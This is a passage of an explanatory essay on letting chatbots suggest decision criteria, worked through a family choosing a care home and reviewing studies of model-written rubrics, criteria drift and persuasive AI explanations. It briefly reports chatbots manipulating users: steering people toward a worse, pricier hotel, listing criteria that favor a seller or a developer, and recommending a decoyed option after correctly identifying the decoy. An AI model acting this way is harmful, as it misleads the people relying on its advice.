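Telling the model about the user did not reliably help. For a business traveler whose company wanted a comfortable stay and would pay for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to 92,562, compared with 513 for actual business guests. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. A model could overreact in a similar way when a family mentions its spending limit.

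Simulated people can also lose their differing priorities when they confer. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had a very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, play three roles at a clinic and rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. At first, each role gave more relative weight to its own concern than the others did, in all 12 comparisons. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only three, and in six it had reversed. When the roles also exchanged arguments, it held in one. Simply averaging the scores kept the differences. The study didn't check the ratings against real patients or staff, but it is a reason not to have a simulated mother, daughter and brother debate until they agree.

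A model's stated weights may not match its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested appeared to give the environment a high weight when researchers asked about its preferences. The models' choices in games implied a much lower weight, mostly because material gains counted for more.

Asking people directly seems to work better. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) derived weights from community members' answers to a survey about who should receive donor hearts. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, at 0.37. The paper also tested language models on predicting people's choices from the explanations those people wrote, and none did better than a weighted sum based on the survey answers.

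People also weight criteria differently, so there may be no single set of weights for a model to match. Kitch and Shah studied reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, who rate each paper on three criteria and then give it an overall score. They estimate that nearly 16% of the decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the three ratings in the way typical of the group.

The family can still use a model to run the process, as long as the numbers come from its members. Each of them could start a separate chat with a request like this:

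> Help me weight safety, contentment and cost as I choose between these two homes. Don't suggest any weights or tell me what most people choose. Ask me the swing-weighting questions one at a time, using the actual differences between the homes. Then show me the totals and how much each weight would have to change for the other home to score higher.

Their mother should answer for herself if she can. Suppose the brother values 200 a month at 15 points of contentment and the daughter values it at 5. Averaging their answers gives 10, which is a tie. Finding out why they differ would be more useful. The brother may be worried about paying his share for many years, in which case the daughter could offer to cover part of it.

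## Testing criteria on real cases

The family now has three criteria (safety, contentment and cost) and a weight for each. The list could still leave out whatever makes a home good for their mother, or include something that only sounds relevant. Five simple tests can expose faults like these, though each test misses some.

### Cases with a known outcome

Suppose a friend's father lived happily in Home C for three years, while an aunt left Home D after two miserable months. The family scores both homes on its criteria, using only what a visitor could have found out beforehand. If Home D scores higher, the criteria probably leave out whatever went wrong there or give it too little weight. This is the only one of the tests that compares the criteria with how a choice turned out.

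A few cases can't prove much. Criteria unrelated to quality would still put the better of two homes first half the time, and would get all three pairs right one time in eight. The outcomes can also mislead, since the aunt might have hated any home, and what suited the friend's father might not suit their mother.

The family should do this scoring itself, because a chatbot may not apply a criterion as written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading health advice, which should have reversed the verdicts. The grading model still gave the same verdict on 83% of one chatbot's answers and 68% of another's.

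### Whether each criterion separates the homes

The family has already set aside items that don't differ between the homes, such as the elevator. But two homes can also look alike because a criterion is too vague. Both will pass "staff are caring", while "staff stopped to talk to residents during our visit" may be true of only one. *RubricRAG* describes the same problem in grading health advice, where good and bad answers both met the broadest criteria and many pairs of answers tied.

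Model-written criteria often give two answers nearly the same score. *Rubricon* (2026) compared six automatic methods of writing rubrics for pairs of answers. Depending on the method, the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10 in only 46% to 62% of comparisons.

This test can't show that a difference matters. The homes may also differ in the color of their carpets.

### Removing one criterion at a time

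With the weights from swing weighting, Home B leads by about 53 to 47. The family can drop each criterion in turn, rescale the other weights so that they add up to 1, and see who wins:

| Criterion removed | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 53 |
| Cost | 43 | 57 |
| Safety | 13 | 87 |
| Contentment | 100 | 0 |

Home B wins unless contentment is removed, so the family should use its next visit to check whether their mother really would be so much happier there. The family learns little from removing safety or cost, because both favor Home A and removing either can only widen Home B's lead. They would learn more by varying the weights.

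Duplicates can also hide a criterion's influence. In the earlier five-item list, three of the other items stood in for safety. If the family removed "safety", Home A would still win by 70 to 57.5, and safety would seem not to matter. The family should therefore merge duplicates before removing any criteria. Removing criteria also can't reveal one that was never on the list.

### Asking again

The family can open a new chat, describe the decision in different words and ask for criteria again, then do the same with another company's model. If an important item appears in only one of the lists, the contents of the first list depended partly on luck.

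Chance differences between the rubrics a model writes can also affect verdicts. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several rubrics for each of 45 difficult test cases. In 27 cases, the verdict depended on which rubric the researchers used.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since different models can miss the same criteria. A criterion that appears only once may also be the most useful one, if it came from a detail about their mother that the other requests left out.

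### A source outside the model

For each criterion, the family can write down who or what supports it apart from the chatbot. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* sorts rubrics by whether they rest on the task itself, on observed behavior, or on outside knowledge such as professional standards. For a care home, those could be their mother's needs, what relatives saw on visits, and the inspection standards. If the family finds no support for a criterion, they should ask a nurse about it or drop it.

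Outside material also makes criteria less generic. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) compared medical rubrics that a model wrote with and without retrieved reference material. Criteria written with the material were 16 times less likely to have a near-copy in another patient's rubric. Without it, the model kept reusing criteria such as asking how long the symptoms had lasted.

A criterion can come from a real source and still not fit the case. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. A rubric from a similar hotel request limits the price per night and ignores fees. Similarly, a friend's list for a father with dementia may include locked doors, which their mother doesn't need. Some good criteria have no published source. "Keeps her own hours" matters because their mother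 has always lived that way, and her word is enough to justify including it.

### Criteria drift

Anyone who applies a list of criteria to real cases will probably want to change it partway through. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool for developers checking large numbers of language model outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. The developer then marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic checks that agree with those marks.

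Nine developers used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Eight of them worked on a prompt for picking out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Most were pleased with the suggested criteria, but grading the outputs led them to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and to reinterpret criteria they already had. Two developers, for example, first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

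Grading also revealed differences that weren't apparent from the written criteria. All the developers had a rule against hashtags, but one took it to mean that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed.

The developers therefore needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could work out those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. A study of nine experienced developers in one short session can't establish such a general claim, and it didn't measure whether the revised criteria were better. But the dietitians and teachers whom Szymanski and colleagues studied also added criteria after reading answers, and Shankar and colleagues cite research on teachers who revise their marking schemes as they grade.

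It is unclear whether criteria would stop changing with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because new cases keep raising new questions, as they do in court.

One developer who had started with the criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. The family could treat its list as a draft until it has visited a few homes. It should also feel free to change earlier scores. One developer twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, even though they didn't think it was bad.

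### Learning or overfitting

Some changes to a list of criteria improve it. The family thought of "keeps her own hours" only because of a visit, but it was already true of their mother and would matter in any home.

Other changes fit only the cases seen so far, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose the family loves the sunny lounge at Home B and adds "sunny lounge" to its list. The list will then favor Home B partly because the family already did. The family can check this by imagining the same lounge in Home A and asking whether it would count for as much.

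The developers may have changed the proper-noun rule because the original was stricter than they needed, or because they had grown used to the model's mistakes. Which explanation is right depends on how much harm a wrong extraction would do, and they couldn't learn that from the outputs.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners who were refining criteria for a model to apply. The practitioners made criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own verdicts instead. The researchers recommend showing people varied cases so that their criteria don't become too specific.

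Held-back cases provide a stronger check. The family could ignore Homes C and D until the list is finished, then score them. If the list puts Home C first, it has passed a test it wasn't built to pass. If it fails and the family revises it, the family needs a new pair of homes for the next test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly advises people who build AI applications never to use held-back cases to decide on changes, and to refresh the test cases from time to time.

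Held-back cases can't reveal a later change in people's standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted a model to people's ratings of research ideas that predicted their ratings of held-back ideas well. When the same people rated ideas again later, they gave a higher rating to an idea that had not changed. The AI's ideas also seemed to have improved, but the improvement disappeared after adjusting for this shift in ratings.

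Standards can also become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes on pairs of chatbot answers from 18 models that had not changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points. The family can make a similar correction by scoring Home A again after visiting Home B. If Home A's score has fallen but the home hasn't changed, the old score is no longer a fair comparison with Home B's.

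### RubricBench: do model-written criteria lead to the right verdict?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *RubricBench*. They took 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The pairs covered general chat, following instructions, science and mathematics, coding, and safety. They chose pairs that were hard to judge. In some, the request made several demands at once. In others, the worse answer looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident, or an answer reached a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning.

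Experts who had not seen the answers wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request. Models then judged the pairs with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the experts' criteria. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, and guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Human criteria | Its own criteria | No criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 |
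| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 |

Every model did far better with human criteria than with its own. The gap ranges from 22 to 28 points, and Zhang and colleagues summarize it as 27. Most of the gap comes from the criteria rather than the judging, because people also did worse with a model's criteria. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% with Gemini's. This result is closest to the family's situation, in which a model writes the list and people apply it.

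To see what was wrong with the models' lists, Zhang and colleagues matched them with the experts' lists. They used two measures:

- Recall is the share of the experts' items that the model's list matches.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the model's items that match nothing on the experts' list.

Suppose the experts wrote 5 items and the model wrote 8. If the model's list matches 3 of the experts' items, recall is 3/5, or 60%. If 5 of the model's items match nothing on the experts' list, the hallucination rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for an unmatched item, which may be sensible. Across five methods of writing rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%.

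These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues required an item to check the same thing as the expert's item and not be much broader. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* that a combined matching score fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 under a stricter definition of a match.

The models' lists also had a higher share of unnecessary items. Another model rated how necessary each item was to the request, and 17.9% of the model-written items got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones.

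The more serious failures came from accepting a faulty request. One person asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic and so favored an answer that assumed 3%. Similarly, a list of criteria for choosing between two care homes assumes that the mother has to move into one.

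Extra computation helped little. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Rounds of revision also made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% when it was given just two of the experts' items, chosen at random, for each pair.

RubricBench tests the grading of chatbot answers, so applying its results to choosing a care home is an inference. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary cases, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that tend to mislead models. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) offers some evidence from another kind of grading. It tested automatic scoring of students' short written answers and found that replacing human rubrics with model-written ones didn't consistently preserve performance. In one set of answers, the human rubric based scores on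 how many scientific questions a student had asked, while the model's rubric emphasized depth of understanding.

### Newer results

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues tested newer models on 230 of the RubricBench pairs. The judge was right 75.1% of the time with human criteria and 47.1% with criteria from Qwen3.7-flash, which was about the same as with no criteria. Their system, which adapts criteria that people wrote for earlier requests, raised accuracy to 53.3%, 21.8 points below the result with human criteria.

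In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly matched the accuracy of human criteria by learning from known cases. Their system starts from more than 36,000 pairs of answers with the better one marked. A model suggests what distinguishes the better answer from the worse, and the system learns from the pairs which criteria to use and how much weight to give each. On RubricBench it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for human criteria and 59.0% for criteria the same model wrote unaided. Giving the chosen criteria equal weights lowered accuracy to 64.3%, so much of the gain came from the weighting.

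The learned and human criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and the human criteria were clearly better on safety (92.5% against 83.8%). The training pairs also came from one of RubricBench's sources, although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples. The family has far fewer than 36,000 cases, but it can ask the same kind of question. Asking what was different about Homes C and D may produce sharper criteria than asking what makes a good home.

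Sun and colleagues also found that judging with a poor list of criteria can be less accurate than judging with none. On three broader tests, GPT-OSS-120B was right 87.0% of the time when it judged answers directly, but only 78.5% when it wrote its own criteria first.

Model-written criteria do better when the model can study the case first and the outcome is clear. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), a model explored a software project before writing criteria for fixing a fault. Another model then scored proposed fixes, and the researchers compared the scores with the results of running the project's tests. Within a task, a working fix scored higher than a failing one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. This isn't comparable with the RubricBench figures because the fixes were not chosen to be hard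 to tell apart. Some disagreements arose because the tests didn't match the task, so the outcomes used to check the scores can also be wrong.

### How much the choice of model matters

Criteria from different models can vary a lot in quality. *GenRubric* (2026) measured how closely answer rankings based on models' rubrics matched a reference ranking, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.2 scored 0.53, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.34.

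The best model may also depend on what the criteria are for. Skalnes and colleagues had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had rubrics by physicians. They edited a chatbot's answers to satisfy every item on a model's rubric, then checked whether the answers also did better on the physicians' rubric. Only Claude Opus 5's rubrics produced a reliable gain: the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics were best at detecting answers that the researchers had made worse by the physicians' standards.

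All three models' rubrics were much better for detecting when an answer got worse than for guiding improvements to it. When the researchers edited answers to fail a model's rubric, the edited answers also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. If this carries over to care homes, a chatbot's list of criteria will be more useful for ruling out a bad home than for choosing between two decent ones.

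A newer model's criteria may need more pruning. Deng and colleagues compared the criteria that successive versions of one model wrote from the request alone. Qwen3.8-flash matched 53% of the human criteria, up from 40% for Qwen3.7-flash, but only 29% of its own criteria matched a human one, down from 41%. Its criteria still led to correct verdicts more often, 54.9% of the time compared with 47.1%.

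## What goes wrong when the list is accepted unexamined

Whoever controls the criteria can determine the outcome even when someone else makes the decision. A tidy list from a chatbot can look finished, and the family may be tempted to start scoring straight away. If safety and contentment count equally and cost is left aside, Home B leads by 65 to 60. If the list omits contentment, only safety remains and Home A leads by 80 to 50. The omission changes the result even though the family still visits both homes, scores them honestly and makes the decision.

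Omitting a criterion doesn't always change the choice. With contentment on the list, Home A still scores higher if safety gets more than about 57% of the weight, so a family that would have given contentment only a third would have chosen Home A anyway. But nobody can check this for a criterion they have never thought of, because they have neither a weight nor scores for it.

The omission is also hard to notice because everything on the list may be true. If a chatbot wrongly claims that Home A has a nurse on duty at night, the family can phone and ask, but if the list leaves out a criterion, they have no claim to check.

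### Rare concerns that decide the matter

A list of common criteria will leave out most unusual concerns, even though many families have one. Suppose there are ten such concerns, each independently decisive for one family in twenty. The list could reasonably omit all ten, but then about 40% of families (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would be missing at least one criterion that should decide their choice.

The warning sign is that every item on the list would suit any resident of any home. To find missing criteria, each member of the family could imagine that their mother moved into the top-ranked home and was miserable within two months, then write down the most likely reason. If the reason is that she sat alone every evening after the lounge closed, and nothing on the list covers her evenings, the family has found a new candidate criterion.

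### Measurable things crowding out the rest

Prices, inspection ratings and staff ratios are easy to look up, but it takes several visits to learn whether carers are kind. A list can therefore fill up with criteria that are easy to measure.

Models seem to lean heavily on ratings when they choose for themselves. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, choose among three products. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57 points. The researchers note that the size of the rating effect left less room for other attributes to affect the choice. The study tested how models choose, not which criteria they would list, but a family that asks for a ranking of its criteria might see the same tendency.

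Keeney's requirement that every objective be measurable is good practice, but it can make the problem worse. "Good atmosphere" fails that test as written. The family should then reword it, but deleting it is quicker. Deleting it amounts to scoring both homes the same for atmosphere, which is a worse guess than a rough score from a visit. The daughter could sit in each lounge for an hour and count how often a carer talks to a resident about something other than their care. An hour is a small sample, but it would give her some evidence.

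### Values presented as facts

"Safety is the most important factor in choosing a care home" is a judgment about how much risk a resident should accept in exchange for freedom, but it sounds like a fact that someone could look up.

*BiasLab* (2026) found that language models lean consistently one way on contested workplace questions, such as remote work, the length of the working week and gaps in a job applicant's history. Someone who asks a model about these questions expects a neutral summary of the evidence but gets a preference. The models often rejected one side more strongly than they endorsed the other. In a list of criteria, the equivalent of rejecting a side is leaving out the criteria that favour it. A model that leaned toward protecting residents might never write "free to go out alone", and the family would have no reason to suspect that the omission reflected a preference.

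Words such as "essential", "appropriate" and "should" often indicate a value judgment. The family can split each item that contains one into a factual claim and a judgment. For example, they can check with Home A whether its residents have fewer falls, and ask their mother whether fewer falls are worth less freedom to walk about. It may also help to ask the model for the best list from someone who puts safety first and then, in a new chat, for the best list from someone who puts independence first. Criteria that appear on only one list probably depend on values.

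### The same list for everyone

If thousands of families ask similar chatbots the same question, they will get similar lists. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied how letting models choose affects variety. In its second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalog of 150. The researchers compared these picks with those of agents based on language models, and found that using the agents made choices less distinctive and less diverse. The effect is probably smaller for people who take only their criteria from a model, because they still choose for themselves.

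A common list may do no harm when one family uses it, but it causes problems when many families share its gaps. If families overlooked different things, a home that neglected its residents' evenings would still lose some families to competitors, but if they all overlook evenings, no home has a competitive reason to keep its lounge open then. Shared lists also make friends' advice less useful as a check, because a friend who recommends the same five criteria may have got them from the same chatbot.

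A family can't detect this by rereading its own list. It could ask each adviser where their criteria came from, and look for someone whose parent moved into a home before chatbots were common. It also helps if families write their own lists first, because that preserves some of the differences between them.

### Lists that favor a seller or developer

A chatbot on a care-home company's website could, without saying anything false, suggest criteria that favor the company's homes, such as an on-site cinema, and leave out how often the fees go up. A referral service that earns commission has a similar motive and could do the same.

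*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting people from manipulative chatbots. In one scenario, an AI steered people toward a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Half of those without protection chose it, compared with 13% of those who received warnings during the conversation. When the researchers combined the warnings with a step meant to make people stop and think, the result was not reliably different from no protection or from the warnings alone. This is good evidence that timely warnings can help, but it is unclear whether the extra step adds to them or gets in the way. People in this scenario could also compare ratings and prices. A hidden interest would be harder to spot in a list of criteria, because there may be no visibly worse option.

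A model's suggestions may also favor its developer's interests. *BiasLab* found that models uniformly favored using AI in hiring, and it cautions employers not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt AI for this purpose. The bias may come from the training text rather than any commercial aim, but the advice is biased either way. A family should be equally careful if a chatbot suggests "uses AI to monitor residents" as a sign of quality.

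Before scoring the homes, the family can note which one each criterion is likely to favor. If nearly all of them favor the home whose website supplied the list, the family should get another list from a source with no stake in the choice. It can also ask which criteria a competing home would add.

### Fluent reasons that discourage checking

Chatbots usually explain their suggestions, and a good explanation should make a bad suggestion easier to catch. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether it does in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, working with MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures, on the first round of a competition for health projects. Seventy-two experts connected with the program and 156 other people, mostly students, screened 48 entries against five criteria and failed any entry that fell short on one. Three criteria were factual, such as whether the project had reached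 the prototype stage, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to merit a reviewer's time.

Screeners worked alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the recommendations and written reasons for them. Each screener tried two of the three arrangements. The table covers entries that GPT-4 recommended failing, and gives the increase in screeners' likelihood of failing them compared with working alone, in percentage points:

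| GPT-4's grounds for failing the entry | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of fact | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Matters of opinion | 20.3 | 31.8 |

The reasons made the recommendations considerably more persuasive on matters of opinion, but made no reliable difference on matters of fact. People and the model also disagreed most on the entries that were matters of opinion, 76% of which screeners working alone had passed. The experts were as easily swayed as everyone else.

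How the reasons affected the quality of the choices is less certain. In that version of the study, screeners who saw only recommendations picked better entries than both other groups, as judged by outside reviewers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved quality but recommendations with reasons did not. The accounts differ on whether people who saw reasons did better than people with no AI. In both, adding reasons made people more compliant without improving their choices.

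People were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject something, including mistaken ones. This matters if the family members ask a chatbot which of their own criteria to drop. The chatbot could argue smoothly that "keeps her own hours" is a minor preference that most residents adjust to, and the family might delete the only item that came from knowing their mother.

A larger experiment on factual questions had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. Plainly worded explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and none of the explanations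 made people more accurate.

Some explanations do help people object. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalized women or non-White borrowers. The explanation gave them a fact about how the system worked that they could compare with their own values, whereas GPT-4's reasons in the screening study were closer to an argument for its verdict. So when the family asks a chatbot why a criterion matters, they could also ask what evidence supports the claim and which residents it would not apply to.

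Making people write their own reasons also seems to work. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which 129 students in a data science course each received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had written. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited a made-up or misused theory with invented references. The students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half also had to write a short justification for each decision.

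| Share of suggestions accepted | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The students who wrote justifications rejected more of the flawed suggestions but no more of the sound ones. This experiment is the closest one here to the family's task of going through a list and deciding what to keep. The students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, often with justifications like "it's reasonable" or "worth adding". The family could set a stricter rule by keeping only criteria they can justify with a sentence about their mother that would not be true of most other residents' families. Safety and cost would fail this rule even though they belong on the list, so the rule works best for less familiar criteria.

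### How recommendations change people's standards

People can follow a biased recommendation even when they have the information they need to reject it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose applicants to interview for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants read five resumes and picked three. Two white applicants and two Asian, Black or Hispanic applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was unqualified. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

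Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favored white or non-white applicants, participants favored the same group. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its recommendations about 90% of the time. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

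Because the four applicants were equally qualified, nobody had to pick a worse candidate to agree with the AI. That probably made people easier to sway than if there had been a clear favorite. But choices between decent care homes are often close too, and a slight bias in the criteria could decide one.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require, even if they don't make people less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence for and against the theme but received no recommendation.

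Benk and Miller measured two things separately. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes real themes from false ones. The threshold is how much evidence they want before they answer yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

- Sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
- Threshold = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

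Someone who accepts 60% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and a threshold of −0.5 × (0.25 − 1.28), or about 0.51. In the experiment, recommendations with explanations lowered the threshold by 0.34 compared with no AI. If this person's threshold fell by the same amount and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would accept about 72% of the real themes and 17% of the false ones. With equal numbers of real and false themes, their accuracy would hardly change (75% before and 78% after), but a larger share of their mistakes would be accepting false themes rather than missing real ones.

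Recommendations alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and adding the exploration tool made little difference (a drop of 0.21). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given only recommendations. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle made people better at it but didn't keep their threshold from falling.

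People without AI were cautious and missed many real themes, so a lower threshold for saying yes might have helped some of them. The danger is that the threshold changes without anyone deciding to change it. A family that sees "essential" beside a candidate criterion may accept it on less evidence than they would normally want. The family could instead ask the chatbot to set out the evidence for and against each item without giving a verdict.

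There may be no simple fix. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. They classed the effects of the remedies as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are at least relevant to the family.

### What nobody seems to have tested

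Most of these experiments tested recommendations or answers. A direct test of criteria lists would give people the same facts about the same homes, randomly vary which criteria a language model's list includes, and measure whether their choices change. No one appears to have published such an experiment. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) sounds similar, but it varied whether participants could decide who selected the information for training an AI adviser, not which criteria participants received.

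In one older experiment on shopping, including a product attribute in an online recommendation tool made that attribute more prominent in people's purchase decisions, and the effect could persist when the tool was no longer available. The experiment did not involve language models, but there is no obvious reason their lists would have less influence.

The order of a list can affect people's choices even when the list is complete. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) began with the information that favored one of two brands. That brand became the early leader, and people then judged the remaining attributes in its favor, even when it was the inferior brand. For a related experiment in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) had people rate some options and later showed them the same options with the weaker one's good points first. Most people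 then chose the option they had rated as inferior.

Order affects real purchases as well. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues varied the order in which customers chose features of custom-made suits and new cars. This changed the suits people designed and how much they paid for their cars, because it affected how often they accepted the seller's default option.

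A chatbot that lists safety first may therefore give Home A an early lead, and the family may then take Home B's advantage in contentment less seriously. Carlson and colleagues reduced this effect by encouraging people to consider one brand at a time instead of one attribute at a time. The family could read everything about Home B before turning to Home A, or the brother could start from the bottom of the list while the daughter starts from the top. If they then favor different homes, the order may be part of the reason.

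### Compared with what the family would have used

A strong reply to these concerns is that the people in the order experiments had no AI to mislead them, and that people who write their own lists leave out many of their own criteria. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, cite many studies in which people's preferences changed with the order of the information, its wording or the method of asking. The fair comparison is between the AI's list and the criteria the family would have used without it, which might have come from a brochure, a neighbor's story or whatever impressed them at the first home they visited.

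The omission calculation can also support using the chatbot. If the family would have thought only of safety, a chatbot's list that adds contentment changes the winner from Home A to Home B.

A large trial partly supports the reply. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that studies how people make decisions, gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States problems designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no AI, another could click to use a chatbot, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to help them reflect instead of giving answers. All the versions used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

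BIT measured each bias by changing a detail that should not have affected the answer and seeing how far the answers moved:

| Bias and the detail that changed | Measure | No AI | Had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: a larger payment already made for a worse meeting room | Rise in the share keeping the room | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: one unlucky delay on the better route to an airport | Rise in the share switching to the worse route | 32 points | 10 points |
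| Anchoring: a random number of 50,000 instead of 100 | Rise in the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy: an extra magazine subscription that nobody should want | Fall in the share choosing the cheapest subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

The anchoring result is the most relevant to lists. People without AI knew the number was random, but it still moved the typical estimate by more than twice the correct answer of about 9,900. The chatbot removed most of that effect.

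But the chatbot made the decoy effect larger. When BIT tried out the problem, the chatbot could correctly identify the decoy and explain that it pushes people toward the most expensive subscription. It then recommended that subscription as the logical choice, based on the comparison the decoy was there to create. A family asking for criteria could likewise get a sound warning about a bias, followed by a suggestion shaped by that same bias.

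The results are less secure than the trial's size suggests. Among people with no AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective version. BIT calculated that, on worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse. The reflective chatbot did not clearly reduce any of the first three biases, and people who had used a chatbot did not do better on similar problems afterward without one. The first three problems had a right or at least standard answer that a model could supply, but there is no such answer to how much an old woman's evenings should count.

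The reply therefore justifies using a model's list, but it doesn't justify using the list unexamined. Suppose 50 of 100 families would think of contentment unaided, and that a chatbot's list includes it 80% of the time, whether or not the family would have thought of it:

| How the family gets its criteria | Families with contentment on the list |
|---|---|
| Own list only | 50 |
| Chatbot's list only | 80 |
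| Own list, then the chatbot's list, then a merged list | 90 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing their own list of criteria with a chatbot's helps 40 families and harms 10. Those 10 would have thought of contentment themselves but trusted a list that left it out. Writing their own list first and merging it with the chatbot's would protect them, but only if they kept contentment when the chatbot offered a fluent reason to drop it. Merging would have less of an advantage if families and chatbots tended to miss the same things.

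## Telling advice from delegation

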